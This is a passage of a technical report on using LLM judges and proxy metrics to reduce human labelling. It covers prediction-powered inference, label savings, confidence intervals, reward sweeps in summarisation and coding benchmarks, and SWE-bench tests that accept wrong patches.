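A proxy that is too inaccurate to replace trusted labels can still reduce the number an evaluator needs. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a judge model's scores average 0.70 on 10,000 unlabelled outputs. On 100 labelled outputs the judge averages 0.72 and the trusted labels average 0.62, so the judge is 0.10 too generous. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. A refinement adds a weight λ, which controls how much the judge's scores count:

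estimate = average label + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs).

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the judge is, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample.

The method works because the judge predicts part of the variation in the labels, and the large unlabelled sample averages that part out. The small labelled sample only has to deal with the rest. If n outputs have labels and N don't, and ρ is the correlation between judge and label, the best λ multiplies the variance of the estimate by

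1 − ρ² × N / (n + N).

When N is much larger than n, this is close to 1 − ρ², so the evaluator can get the same precision with a fraction ρ² fewer labels.

| Correlation ρ | Share of labels saved | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 3% | 103 |
| 0.40 | 16% | 119 |
| 0.59 | 35% | 153 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 278 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 526 |

Simulations by Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, agree with the formula. At a correlation of 0.9, 500 labels and 1,000 unlabelled outputs were worth roughly 1,100 labels, and the formula gives 1,087. They also tested a real judge model on 568 conversations in which an AI assistant may have behaved unsafely. The judge called 65.5% of them risky and the experts 52.5%, and the correlation between their verdicts was 0.59. By the formula, 100 expert labels and the judge's verdicts on the other 468 conversations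 are worth about 140 labels. The correction removes the judge's 13-point bias, so the bias doesn't reduce the number of labels saved.

How often a judge agrees with people is a poor guide to how many human labels it saves. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, had GPT-5.2 judge about 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. It agreed with the human choice 68.34% of the time. Agreement rose to 72.05% on the 5,360 pairs that included an answer from GPT-4-1106-Preview, the strongest of the most frequently compared models. But the correlation between the judge's choices and people's choices on those pairs was only 0.1822, which reduces the number of human labels needed by about 3%. GPT-4-1106-Preview won 76% of its comparisons, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with people 76% of the time, with a correlation of zero.

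Dorner, Nastl and Hardt showed in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge's bias can save more than half of the labels. They found even smaller savings in practice. To illustrate, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge grades 900 of the answers correctly. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 100 correct ones. Then ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the true labels, is 0.44. If the judge instead accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, ρ² is only 0.20.

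A more sophisticated formula won't help much here. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that when labels and verdicts are both either right or wrong, prediction-powered inference with the best λ has the lowest possible variance in large samples. It also outperforms an older correction that estimates how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, then solves for the true rate.

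Larger savings in human labels therefore require more information than the judge's verdict alone. Xu and Sun get some by training a classifier on the text of the prompt and the two answers to predict whether the judge will agree with people. They use the judge's verdicts only where the classifier predicts agreement, and they apply the same filter to labelled and unlabelled pairs to avoid adding bias. With 100 to 500 human labels, their method had a lower error than ordinary prediction-powered inference in every setting they tried, while the ordinary method barely improved on using the human labels alone. A fair comparison also has to count the human labels used to train the classifier.

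When two models are being compared, a different correlation determines how many human labels a proxy saves. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studies machine translation, where human graders score two systems on the same texts. The share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in automatic scores. Taking differences largely cancels the difficulty of the text, as in a within-input check, so a proxy that mainly predicts difficulty can save many labels when reporting one model's level but few when comparing two models. Squaring also removes the sign of the correlation, so a proxy that reliably scores the worse translation higher can save labels too, although it would be badly misleading if used alone.

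*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests using a judge when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not using it when ρ² is below 0.2. By this rule, GPT-5.2 is far too weak a judge for the GPT-4-1106-Preview comparisons, and the safety judge, at 0.35, falls between the two thresholds. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding how many outputs to send to each of several judges with different prices. The method uses mainly the cheap judges when the budget is small and adds the expensive ones as the budget grows.

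Skipping the correction is risky even when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a five-point scale, tests on raw judge scores produced the most false positives when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". The false-positive rate returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because these measures pool all the items, whereas the test compares two conditions. When a judge's scores contain little noise, even a slight bias towards one condition can look significant.

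The correction can increase error when labels are scarce. Jin and Syrgkanis apply a similar correction, equivalent to fixing λ at 1, to the average score of each of their 20 models. It raised the randomised-only proxy's RMSE from 0.109 to 0.250 with 100 randomised labels, or about five per model, but lowered the log-only proxy's RMSE from 0.048 to 0.031 with 800 labels. Tuning λ is meant to prevent such an increase, but it relies on the same few labels.

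### Strong models bunched near the top

A correlation depends on how widely the models differ as well as on the proxy's accuracy. Suppose the true averages of a large group of models have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The squared correlation is 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.80, so the correlation is 0.89. Among the best few models, the true averages might have a standard deviation of only 0.02. The correlation then drops to 0.37, even though the proxy is just as accurate, with an RMSE of 0.05 in both cases. Statisticians call this range restriction.

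A developer can make a proxy appear to fit better by including weak models in the test. If the evaluator is choosing among the top five models, they should measure fit on models of similar quality and report the spread of those models' target scores alongside any correlation.

A low correlation among strong models may still be harmless. If the errors in the example are independent and follow a bell curve, the proxy correctly orders two models that differ by 0.10 about 92% of the time, and two that differ by 0.02 about 61% of the time. But choosing the wrong model loses only 0.02 in the second case, compared with 0.10 in the first, so the average loss from following the proxy is about 0.008 in both.

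The correlation can also be lower when one side wins most of the comparisons. If the first and second answers win equally often across all of Xu and Sun's pairs, and GPT-5.2 chooses them equally often, 68.34% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. On the pairs with GPT-4-1106-Preview, agreement was higher but the correlation was half that, probably partly because one side won 76% of the time and the outcome therefore varied less.

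### Confidence intervals for small samples

With few labels, all of these statistics are uncertain. If 30 labelled outputs give a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.79. The share of labels saved could then be from 9% to 62%, which is too wide a range for planning a labelling budget.

The textbook interval for a percentage is also unreliable in small samples. If a proxy orders 18 of 20 pairs correctly, the textbook formula gives a range from 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for this kind of data, gives 70% to 97%. Arawjo recommends another adjusted formula, the Bonett–Price interval, for the difference between two models' pass rates on the same tasks. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 labels.

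Many researchers instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and measures how much the result varies. Merad and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals below about 50 labels, because the usual approximation becomes unreliable, but Arawjo advises against them below 100, because most versions produced intervals that were too narrow in simulations. Arawjo's evidence seems more relevant to small samples, since Merad and colleagues' main simulation uses 500 labels. However, Arawjo mostly tested general-purpose bootstraps, while Merad and colleagues use one designed for prediction-powered inference. An evaluator with 30 labels could simulate data like their own and check how often each type of interval contains the true value.

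Ten test articles with 20 summaries each make 200 rows, but summaries of the same article tend to be easy or hard together, so an interval that treats the rows as independent will be too narrow. It is safer to calculate the regret for each article and base the interval on those ten numbers. Every random split in Jin and Syrgkanis's benchmark draws on the same 48 articles, so agreement between splits doesn't show how the proxies would do on other articles. To find that out, the evaluator needs more articles rather than more models or splits.

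## The summarisation check: changing the target while the summaries stay fixed

R², rank correlation and regret all measure a proxy against a given target. But an evaluator may have several reasonable definitions of a good summary, and a proxy that fits one may fit another badly. Jin and Syrgkanis check for this with a reward sweep, which here compares two definitions on the same news summaries. They refit every proxy to ratings generated from each definition, so the comparison shows whether the same methods can learn both targets from the same features, but not how a proxy fitted to one target would do on the other.

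### The articles, the summaries and the simulated users

Jin and Syrgkanis selected the benchmark's 48 articles for their difficulty from CNN/DailyMail, a public collection of news stories. Sixteen of the 20 systems use Google's open-weight Gemma 3 language models with various prompts, and the other four copy sentences from the article. Each system has one stored summary per article.

A judge model marks each summary from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, using written definitions. A faithfulness mark of 5 requires no unsupported claims, while a 4 allows minor unsupported details that leave the main facts intact. A coverage mark of 4 means at most one major point is missing. Each summary also has a count of its unsupported claims.

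The articles and summaries are real, but the users are simulated. They fall into four equally common types, each of which weights the four dimensions differently. In the simulated usage log, the choice of system depends on the article, the system's cost and, to an adjustable degree, the user's type.

Each of the 30 repetitions uses about 38 articles for training. These have only 760 summaries in total, so a log of 20,000 records contains each summary 26 times on average. Making the log larger mostly adds repeated ratings of the same summaries.

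### Two targets from the same marks

Let s₁ to s₄ be a summary's four marks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (presumably by dividing by five), and let w₁ to w₄ be one user type's weights, which add up to 1. The smooth target for that type is a weighted average:

smooth = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄.

The sharpened target starts by raising each weight to the 16th power and rescaling the results so that they again add up to 1:

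v_k = w_k¹⁶ / (w₁¹⁶ + w₂¹⁶ + w₃¹⁶ + w₄¹⁶).

It then subtracts a small penalty for the number of unsupported claims, u, and passes the result through a steep S-shaped curve:

ℓ = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + v₃s₃ + v₄s₄ − 0.1 × u/20, limited to the range from 0 to 1

sharpened = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ℓ − 0.9)/0.02)).

For both targets, the benchmark averages the results over the four user types.

Suppose a user type has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Since 0.4¹⁶ is about 100 times as large as 0.3¹⁶, the top dimension gets 99% of the new weight and the second gets almost all of the rest. The final curve turns an ℓ of 0.8 into less than 0.01, 0.88 into 0.27, 0.92 into 0.73, and 1 into more than 0.99. Each unsupported claim lowers ℓ by only 0.005, so the penalty rarely decides the outcome. For this user type, the sharpened target is close to a pass-or-fail test of whether the summary got full marks on the dimension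 the user cares about most. If a user type's top two weights were equal, both dimensions would still count, because equal weights stay equal at any power.

In an invented example, summary P gets 5 for faithfulness and 4 for everything else, while summary Q gets 4 for faithfulness and 5 for everything else. For a user who gives faithfulness a weight of 0.4, the smooth target is 0.88 for P (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8) and 0.92 for Q (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1). On the sharpened target, without the penalty, ℓ is 0.998 for P and 0.802 for Q. The last two columns of the table average over four user types, with the same weights rotated so that each type gives the most weight to a different dimension.

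| | Faithfulness-first user, smooth | Faithfulness-first user, sharpened | Four types, smooth | Four types, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary P | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Summary Q | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Sharpening reverses the faithfulness-first user's preference. The average over the four types still favours Q, but the gap grows from 0.10 to about 0.49.

### Fit and regret under the two targets

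Jin and Syrgkanis measure held-out R² for two linear formulas. One predicts the target from the judge's four marks, and its R² falls from 1.000 on the smooth target to 0.779 on the sharpened one. The other uses the auxiliary features, and its R² goes from 0.161 to 0.171. Regret rises for all four of the proxies they report:

| Learned proxy | Regret, smooth | Regret, sharpened | Sharpened divided by smooth |
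|---|---|---|---|
| Log-only | 0.0125 | 0.048 | 3.8 |
| Pooled | 0.0126 | 0.0423 | 3.4 |
| Randomised-only | 0.0147 | 0.0376 | 2.6 |
| Representation-based | 0.0267 | 0.0773 | 2.9 |

The regrets on the smooth target are small. If the four dimensions have equal weights on average, one mark on one dimension is worth 0.05, so the pooled proxy loses about a quarter of a mark per article.

The R² of 1.000 holds by construction. The smooth target is a weighted sum of the four marks, so a linear formula can reproduce it exactly, regardless of the summaries or the quality of the judge. The drop to 0.779 also follows partly from how the target is defined, because a linear formula can't fit the sharpened target's steep curve. The marks have lost almost none of their information, since the sharpened target is still an exact function of the four marks and the number of unsupported claims.

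This drop in R² doesn't necessarily lead to worse choices. Suppose a dimension's scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 are equally common and correspond to targets of 0, 0 and 1. The best straight line has an R² of 0.75, but it still predicts the highest target for the best summary. To find the cause of the drop, an evaluator can try a more flexible formula with the same features. If R² recovers, the formula was the problem. If it doesn't, the features may be missing something, or there may be too few labels to fit the more flexible formula.

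The auxiliary features show the opposite pattern. Their R² barely changed, but the regret of the representation-based proxy, which relies on them, nearly tripled. R² alone would not have revealed this increase, because it divides the squared error by the target's variance and stays the same if both grow by the same factor, whereas regret is measured in the target's own units.

### Putting the regrets on the same scale

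For the same reason, the increase in regret doesn't prove that the proxies make worse choices. Suppose ten articles each have one summary like P and one like Q, and a proxy picks the better summary on nine of them. Its regret is 0.010 on the smooth target and 0.049 on the sharpened one, even though its choices are identical. Dividing by the regret of a random choice corrects for this:

normalised regret = average regret of the proxy / average over articles of (highest target − mean target across systems).

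A normalised regret of 0 means perfect choices, and 1 means the proxy does no better than picking a system at random. In the example, a random choice loses 0.05 on the smooth target and 0.247 on the sharpened one, so the normalised regret is 0.20 for both. An evaluator can calculate the divisor from the scores of the stored summaries, without collecting new labels. Averaging over articles before dividing is safer than dividing for each article, because all the systems may score almost the same on some articles, and dividing by a number close to zero would give those articles too much influence.

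If the sharpened target varies about three times as much between systems as the smooth one, most of the increase in the table could be a change of scale. Comparing proxies on the same target avoids this problem. The log-only proxy's regret is 15% below the randomised-only proxy's on the smooth target but 27% above it on the sharpened one. The pooled proxy's regret also moves from below the randomised-only proxy's to above it. These reversals are better evidence that the definition of the target matters than the tripling is, because a change of scale can't cause them.

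Jin and Syrgkanis attribute such changes to how well each target matches what a method can represent. A change in the log's bias is another likely cause. In the example, the four user types give summary P between 0.82 and 0.88 on the smooth target, so it hardly matters whose ratings are in the log. On the sharpened target, the faithfulness-first type gives P 0.99 and the other three give it about 0.01. If mainly faithfulness-first users choose the system that wrote P, the logged ratings for that system will be far too high. The benchmark includes settings in which user type does not affect the choice of system, which removes this bias. Comparing the two targets in those settings alone would show how much of the reversal remains.

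The two targets also differ in the weights, the penalty and the final curve all at once, so the results can't show which of these made the difference. A sweep in smaller steps would be more informative. Raising the example's weights to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 puts 40%, 53%, 72%, 91% and 99% of the weight on the top dimension. An evaluator could test these powers first, without the penalty or the curve, and then add each of those separately.

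### More labels, a larger log and the noise in the results

Jin and Syrgkanis also vary the amount of data. The table shows regret on the smooth target, averaged over the 30 repetitions.

| Learned proxy | 2,000 log records, 20 labels | 2,000 log records, 200 labels | 20,000 log records, 20 labels | 20,000 log records, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
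| Log-only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Corrected-log | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |
| Randomised-only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Representation-based | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 0.0365 | 0.0124 |

With 20 randomised labels, the best proxy that uses the log has lower regret than the randomised-only proxy, by 0.0042 with the small log and 0.0020 with the large one. With 200 labels, the randomised-only proxy has slightly lower regret. The representation-based proxy improves the most with extra labels, and its regret falls by about two thirds with the large log.

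Extra labels don't help the pooled proxy, and its regret is almost the same as the log-only proxy's. Its cross-validation probably gave nearly all the weight to the log. Making the log ten times larger reduced the regret of these two proxies by only 4 to 6%, probably because most of the new records repeat summaries already in the smaller log.

The randomised-only proxy also gives a rough measure of the noise in the regret figures. It never uses the log, so its regret should be the same for both log sizes, as Jin and Syrgkanis point out for a separate simulation. But with 20 labels, its regret is 0.0170 in one column and 0.0140 in the other. The difference of 0.0030 presumably comes from different random draws, and it is larger than the log's 0.0020 advantage in the third column. If the two figures are independent estimates of the same number, the difference suggests a standard error of about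 0.002 for each.

A single gap is weak evidence about a standard error, and comparisons within a column may be less noisy if the proxies share the same splits. With 200 labels, the randomised-only figures differ by only 0.0003. However, that proxy's four regrets average 0.0137 here, while the earlier comparison of the two targets gives 0.0147 for what appears to be the same average. With only 20 labels, differences of less than about 0.003 are probably best treated as ties.

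Jin and Syrgkanis summarise 48 settings, which combine six strengths of user influence on the log, two log sizes, two label budgets and both targets. The pooled proxy has the best average rank, 2.0 out of 6, and is among the top three in 43 settings. On average, its regret is 4.8% above that of the best proxy in each setting, compared with 7.9% for the log-only proxy, 8.8% for the randomised-only proxy and 77.6% for the representation-based one. These percentages don't depend on the target's scale, but averaging over both targets hides the reversals between them. An evaluator who knows which target applies should look at the results for that target alone.

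### Do the judge's marks match human ratings?

Both targets use a judge model's marks, so a proxy could fit either one perfectly and still be a poor guide to what readers think. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two judge models with human experts on SummEval, a public dataset of 1,600 summaries produced by 16 systems from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The judges were versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with about 27 billion parameters each.

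The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts' median rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. The last column shows how well one expert agreed with the median of the other two.

| Criterion in SummEval | Closest mark in the benchmark | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert |
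|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Faithfulness | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Relevance | Coverage | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Coherence | Clarity | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Fluency | Clarity | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

On three criteria, the judges did slightly better than a single expert or nearly as well. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because a median of three ratings is less noisy, and so easier to predict, than a median of two.

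The judges marked fluency far too strictly. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma 3 matched the experts' mark only 13% of the time and Qwen 3.5 25%. Part of the disagreement may be because the dataset's summaries are all in lower case and the judges were instructed to look for formatting problems. The judges were better at ranking the summaries than at giving the right mark, as their unrounded scores had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.25 and 0.30).

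Strict marking does little harm on the smooth target, because an error shared by every summary cancels when the summaries are compared. On the sharpened target, a summary that drops from 5 to 4 on a user's top dimension has its reward fall from about 0.99 to 0.01. A judge that is slightly too strict can therefore fail nearly every summary, and the target will no longer distinguish the good ones from the rest.

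Some of this error can be corrected. Haldar and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the experts' ratings from the judge's activations, the numbers it computes before it gives a score. On 320 held-out summaries, agreement on fluency rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma 3 and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen 3.5. Predicting the ratings from the judge's scores instead also helped, but less.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on which people the evaluator asks. SummEval has ratings of the same summaries from the experts and from five crowdworkers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that the scores of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the criterion, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Larger judges agreed more with the experts, but their agreement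 with the crowdworkers stayed close to zero.

Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But differences between systems explained only about 1% of the variance in the crowd's average ratings, compared with 27% for the experts and 40% for the judge. Crowd ratings like these would be useless for choosing a system. The judge's higher figure may partly reflect noise in the experts' ratings, but it could also mean that a judge-based target exaggerates both the differences between systems and the regret from choosing the wrong one.

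A rough calculation shows how these errors can compound. An R² of 0.161 corresponds to a correlation of 0.40 between the auxiliary features' predictions and the judge-based target. Narayanan's judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts. If the features relate to expert ratings only through the judge's marks, the two correlations multiply to 0.22, and the features explain about 5% of the variance in expert ratings. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different judges and summaries. The true share could be higher if the features capture something the judge misses.

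More capable judges don't necessarily solve the problem. Gehrmann asked several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the source article supported each of 7,793 summaries in several languages. Their answers matched the human labels 70 to 74% of the time, and their correlations with those labels were 0.42 to 0.50. An older, specialised model trained on human labels for the same task had a correlation of 0.59. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, so agreement between two judges is not good evidence that either agrees with people. But human annotators agreed with one another only 73% of the time, which limits how well any judge could have done.

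The summaries in SummEval also come from systems older than today's language models, and they contain more obvious errors. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. Crowdworkers and judge models rated the summaries for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, which are close to the four dimensions in Jin and Syrgkanis's benchmark. Both groups usually preferred the human-written summaries, which won 66 to 90% of comparisons according to people and 70 to 95% according to the judges. Both also rated the human-written summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while some models did as well or better on coherence. This agreement is encouraging for comparisons of systems' average scores, but it doesn't show that judges and people agree on individual summaries,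 which is what choosing a system for each article requires.

An evaluator could check the benchmark's judge by asking people who resemble the intended users to mark a random 100 of the 960 summaries on the same four dimensions. Recalculating both targets from the human marks would show how much each one changes. The sharpened target depends almost entirely on marks of 5, so the most useful figure for it is how often people also give a 5 when the judge does.

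## The coding check: sweeping the weight given to whether the fix works

Jin and Syrgkanis's coding benchmark comes closer to a proper sweep than their comparison of two summarisation targets. Its 25 targets differ only in how much they reward a patch for fixing the bug and how they combine three scores for the patch's quality.

### The patches and the target

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, and each starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request). For every pair of issue and coding agent, the benchmark stores one patch from BouncerBench, a public pool of patches that Mathews and Nagappan released in 2025. Jin and Syrgkanis simulate the users, the usage log and the randomised sample, as they did for the summaries.

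Each patch has four scores. The score c₁ records whether the patch fixes the issue, according to the project's tests. The scores c₂, c₃ and c₄ summarise its size, its locality (presumably how few parts of the code it touches) and its focus on the issue. Each type of user has weights w₁ to w₄, which add up to 1, and gives a patch the reward

reward = w₁ × α × c₁ + (1 − w₁) × quality,

quality = (1 − ω) × (weighted average of c₂, c₃ and c₄) + ω × (lowest of c₂, c₃ and c₄).

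The fix-success weight, α, controls how much a working fix counts. The weakest-link weight, ω, controls how much a patch's worst quality score counts against it. At ω = 0 the scoring is additive, and at ω = 1 only the worst of the three scores matters. The target is the average reward over the user types.

Both settings take the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which gives a 5×5 grid. Everything else stays the same: 2,000 log records, 100 randomised labels, a moderate influence of hidden user type on the choice of agent, and one level of noise in the ratings. Jin and Syrgkanis also tried varying the influence of user type and the noise, but this changed the order of the methods less clearly than changing the target did.

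Suppose a user puts half the weight on fix success and splits the rest equally among three quality scores. Patch P passes the tests and has quality scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Patch Q fails the tests but scores 0.9 on all three.

| Fix-success weight α | P, additive | P, weakest-link | Q, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
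| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Under additive scoring, P's reward is 0.5α + 0.25, so the user prefers P once α exceeds 0.4. Under weakest-link scoring, P's quality drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and the preference flips at 0.5.

The α at which the preference flips also depends on the user. It equals the gap in quality multiplied by (1 − w₁)/w₁. Under additive scoring, a user who puts 75% of the weight on success switches to P at α = 0.13. A user who puts 25% on success would switch only at α = 1.2, which is outside the sweep, so this user prefers the broken patch at every α in the sweep.

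### How fit and method ranking change together

Jin and Syrgkanis focus on the representation-based proxy, which here uses a short list of patch statistics as its auxiliary features. From its regret, they subtract the regret of the log-only or pooled proxy, whichever is lower. A negative gap means the representation-based proxy makes better choices.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
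| R² from auxiliary features, additive | 0.347 | – | 0.081 |
| R² from fix success alone, additive | about 0 | – | 0.967 |
| Regret gap, additive | −0.0039 | +0.0003 | +0.0415 |
| Regret gap, ω = 0.25 | −0.0034 | +0.0024 | +0.0375 |

When the target depends only on patch quality, the patch statistics contain some of the relevant information, and 100 labels are enough to learn how to use them. As fix success is given more weight, these statistics become much less useful, because a small, tidy patch may or may not work. The log-only and pooled proxies use features of the full text and 2,000 logged ratings, so they can detect signs of success that the patch statistics leave out.

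This explanation is plausible, but the log-based proxies have both more ratings and more features. The randomised-only proxy uses the same text features but only the 100 labels, so its regret at each weight would help separate the two effects.

The success-only R² describes what the target consists of, not how well any of the six proxies works, because none of them has access to the test results for new patches. The auxiliary features' R² of 0.347 is low for a target made up entirely of size, locality and focus scores. An evaluator who can calculate those scores directly from a patch, as is surely possible for size, doesn't need to learn them from labels.

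The weakest-link weight mainly affects the corrected-log proxy. At α = 0, the corrected-log proxy's regret is higher than the log-only proxy's by about 0.0495 under additive scoring and 0.0126 under pure weakest-link scoring. It is worse than the best log-based method everywhere on the grid, probably because of noise, since the evaluator has only 100 labels for both fitting and tuning the correction.

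### Where the crossover lies

Jin and Syrgkanis place the crossover near α = 0.25, but this estimate is rough. In 20 of the 25 settings, the best method beats the runner-up by less than 0.0015. They treat a difference as substantive only if it exceeds 0.003, which happens in only four settings. The representation-based proxy wins two of these, at α = 0 with ω at 0 and 0.25, and the log-only proxy wins the other two, at α = 1 with ω at 0.75 and 1.

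Linear interpolation between the measured gaps puts the crossover at about α = 0.23 under additive scoring and α = 0.15 at ω = 0.25. If each gap could be off by 0.003, the additive crossover could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.3. For ω of 0.5 or more there is no crossover, because the representation-based proxy doesn't win even at α = 0, although the margins there are tiny.

The paper also contains two inconsistencies. The caption of the regret figure gives 30 repetitions per setting, while the appendix gives 10. At α = 0.25 under additive scoring, the main text reports the representation-based proxy as 0.0003 behind, while the appendix lists it as the winner. Different sets of repetitions could explain the second inconsistency, and a gap this small is a tie in any case.

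The grid itself is too coarse where it matters most. Fix success explains almost none of the target at α = 0, so success and quality must be nearly uncorrelated, and their variances simply add. An R² of 0.967 at α = 1 then means that success contributes about 29 times as much variance as quality (0.967/0.033). Its contribution grows with the square of α, which gives the following estimates:

| Fix-success weight α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
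|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the target's variance from success | 0% | 65% | 88% | 94% | 97% |

Two thirds of the change therefore happens in the first step, and the other three steps compare targets that are nearly the same. Success alone would explain as much of the target by α = 0.13 as the auxiliary features do at α = 0. A crossover at 0.13 and one at 0.23 would look almost identical on this grid.

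The regret gaps at different weights aren't on the same scale either. For the user in the example, the highest possible reward rises from 0.5 at α = 0 to 1 at α = 1, and by the same variance estimate, the target's standard deviation across patches grows by a factor of about 5.5. The final gap of 0.0415 is about ten times the representation-based proxy's initial advantage, but dividing it by 5.5 gives 0.0075, which is only about twice that advantage. As with the summaries, the change in which method is ahead is better evidence than the size of the gap.

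### Designing a reward sweep

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems with the same patches and labels. The simplest improvement is to make the weights add up to 1 at every step:

reward = s × c₁ + (1 − s) × quality.

Here s is the share of the weight on success. For a user with w₁ = 0.5, Jin and Syrgkanis's formula gives a share of only 20% at α = 0.25 and 50% at α = 1. With the new formula, the preference between P and Q flips at s = 0.29 under additive scoring and 0.33 under weakest-link scoring. The new formula keeps the range of possible rewards the same as s changes, but the spread between real patches can still change, because a pass-or-fail score usually varies more than an average of several quality scores. The evaluator should therefore still report normalised regret.

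The values of α should be spaced so that the share of the target's variance due to success rises in even steps. Based on the variance estimate above, α values of about 0.09, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.37 would give shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The evaluator needs only the stored scores to find such values, so can choose them before fitting any proxy.

Every step should use the same data splits, sampled records and random draws. The evaluator can then calculate the difference between two proxies within each repetition and base the standard error on those differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.006, the standard error of their average is 0.0019 with 10 repetitions and 0.0011 with 30, so a gap of 0.003 is 1.6 standard errors with 10 repetitions and 2.7 with 30. It is best to fix the threshold for a tie in advance and report the crossover as a range.

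The sweep should also concentrate on targets that somebody might want. When α is below 0.4, the additive formula ranks Q, a tidy patch that doesn't work, above P, an untidy one that does. Few developers would share that preference. The representation-based proxy wins clearly only at α = 0, where whether the fix works adds nothing to the score. A more realistic target might multiply success by quality, so that Q scores 0 and P scores 0.5. Quality would then matter only for choosing between working patches.

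### Tests that accept wrong patches

Jin and Syrgkanis's c₁ is a test result, although they call it "true fix success". SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that originally fixed each issue. A patch must pass the tests that failed before that change and must not break any that already passed. The developers wrote these tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests can miss mistakes that the developers didn't make.

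Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how often this happens. They had a language model write extra tests for the code around each fix. The model then produced faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote more tests to catch them. Yu and colleagues ran the enlarged test sets on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-scoring submissions to the public leaderboard, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The top submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. The rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards was 0.82.

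In one of their examples, a change to the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original fix converts the password to text first, but the original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django issue where the tests check a function's immediate output but not the URL-handling code that depends on it, so an incomplete fix passes.

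Added tests can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with added tests tied to details of the original fix, and they revised or removed those tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

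*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) estimates this more directly by rechecking 90 Django patches that had passed the original tests. Of the 60 that the stronger tests had rejected, eight were correct and had been rejected mostly because a test required a particular helper name or message. Of the 30 that had passed both sets of tests, three were wrong. If the proportion of wrongful rejections held across all the projects, about 17% of patches that pass the original tests would be wrong instead of 19.8%, not counting wrong patches that the stronger tests also miss.

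### Tests that reject correct patches

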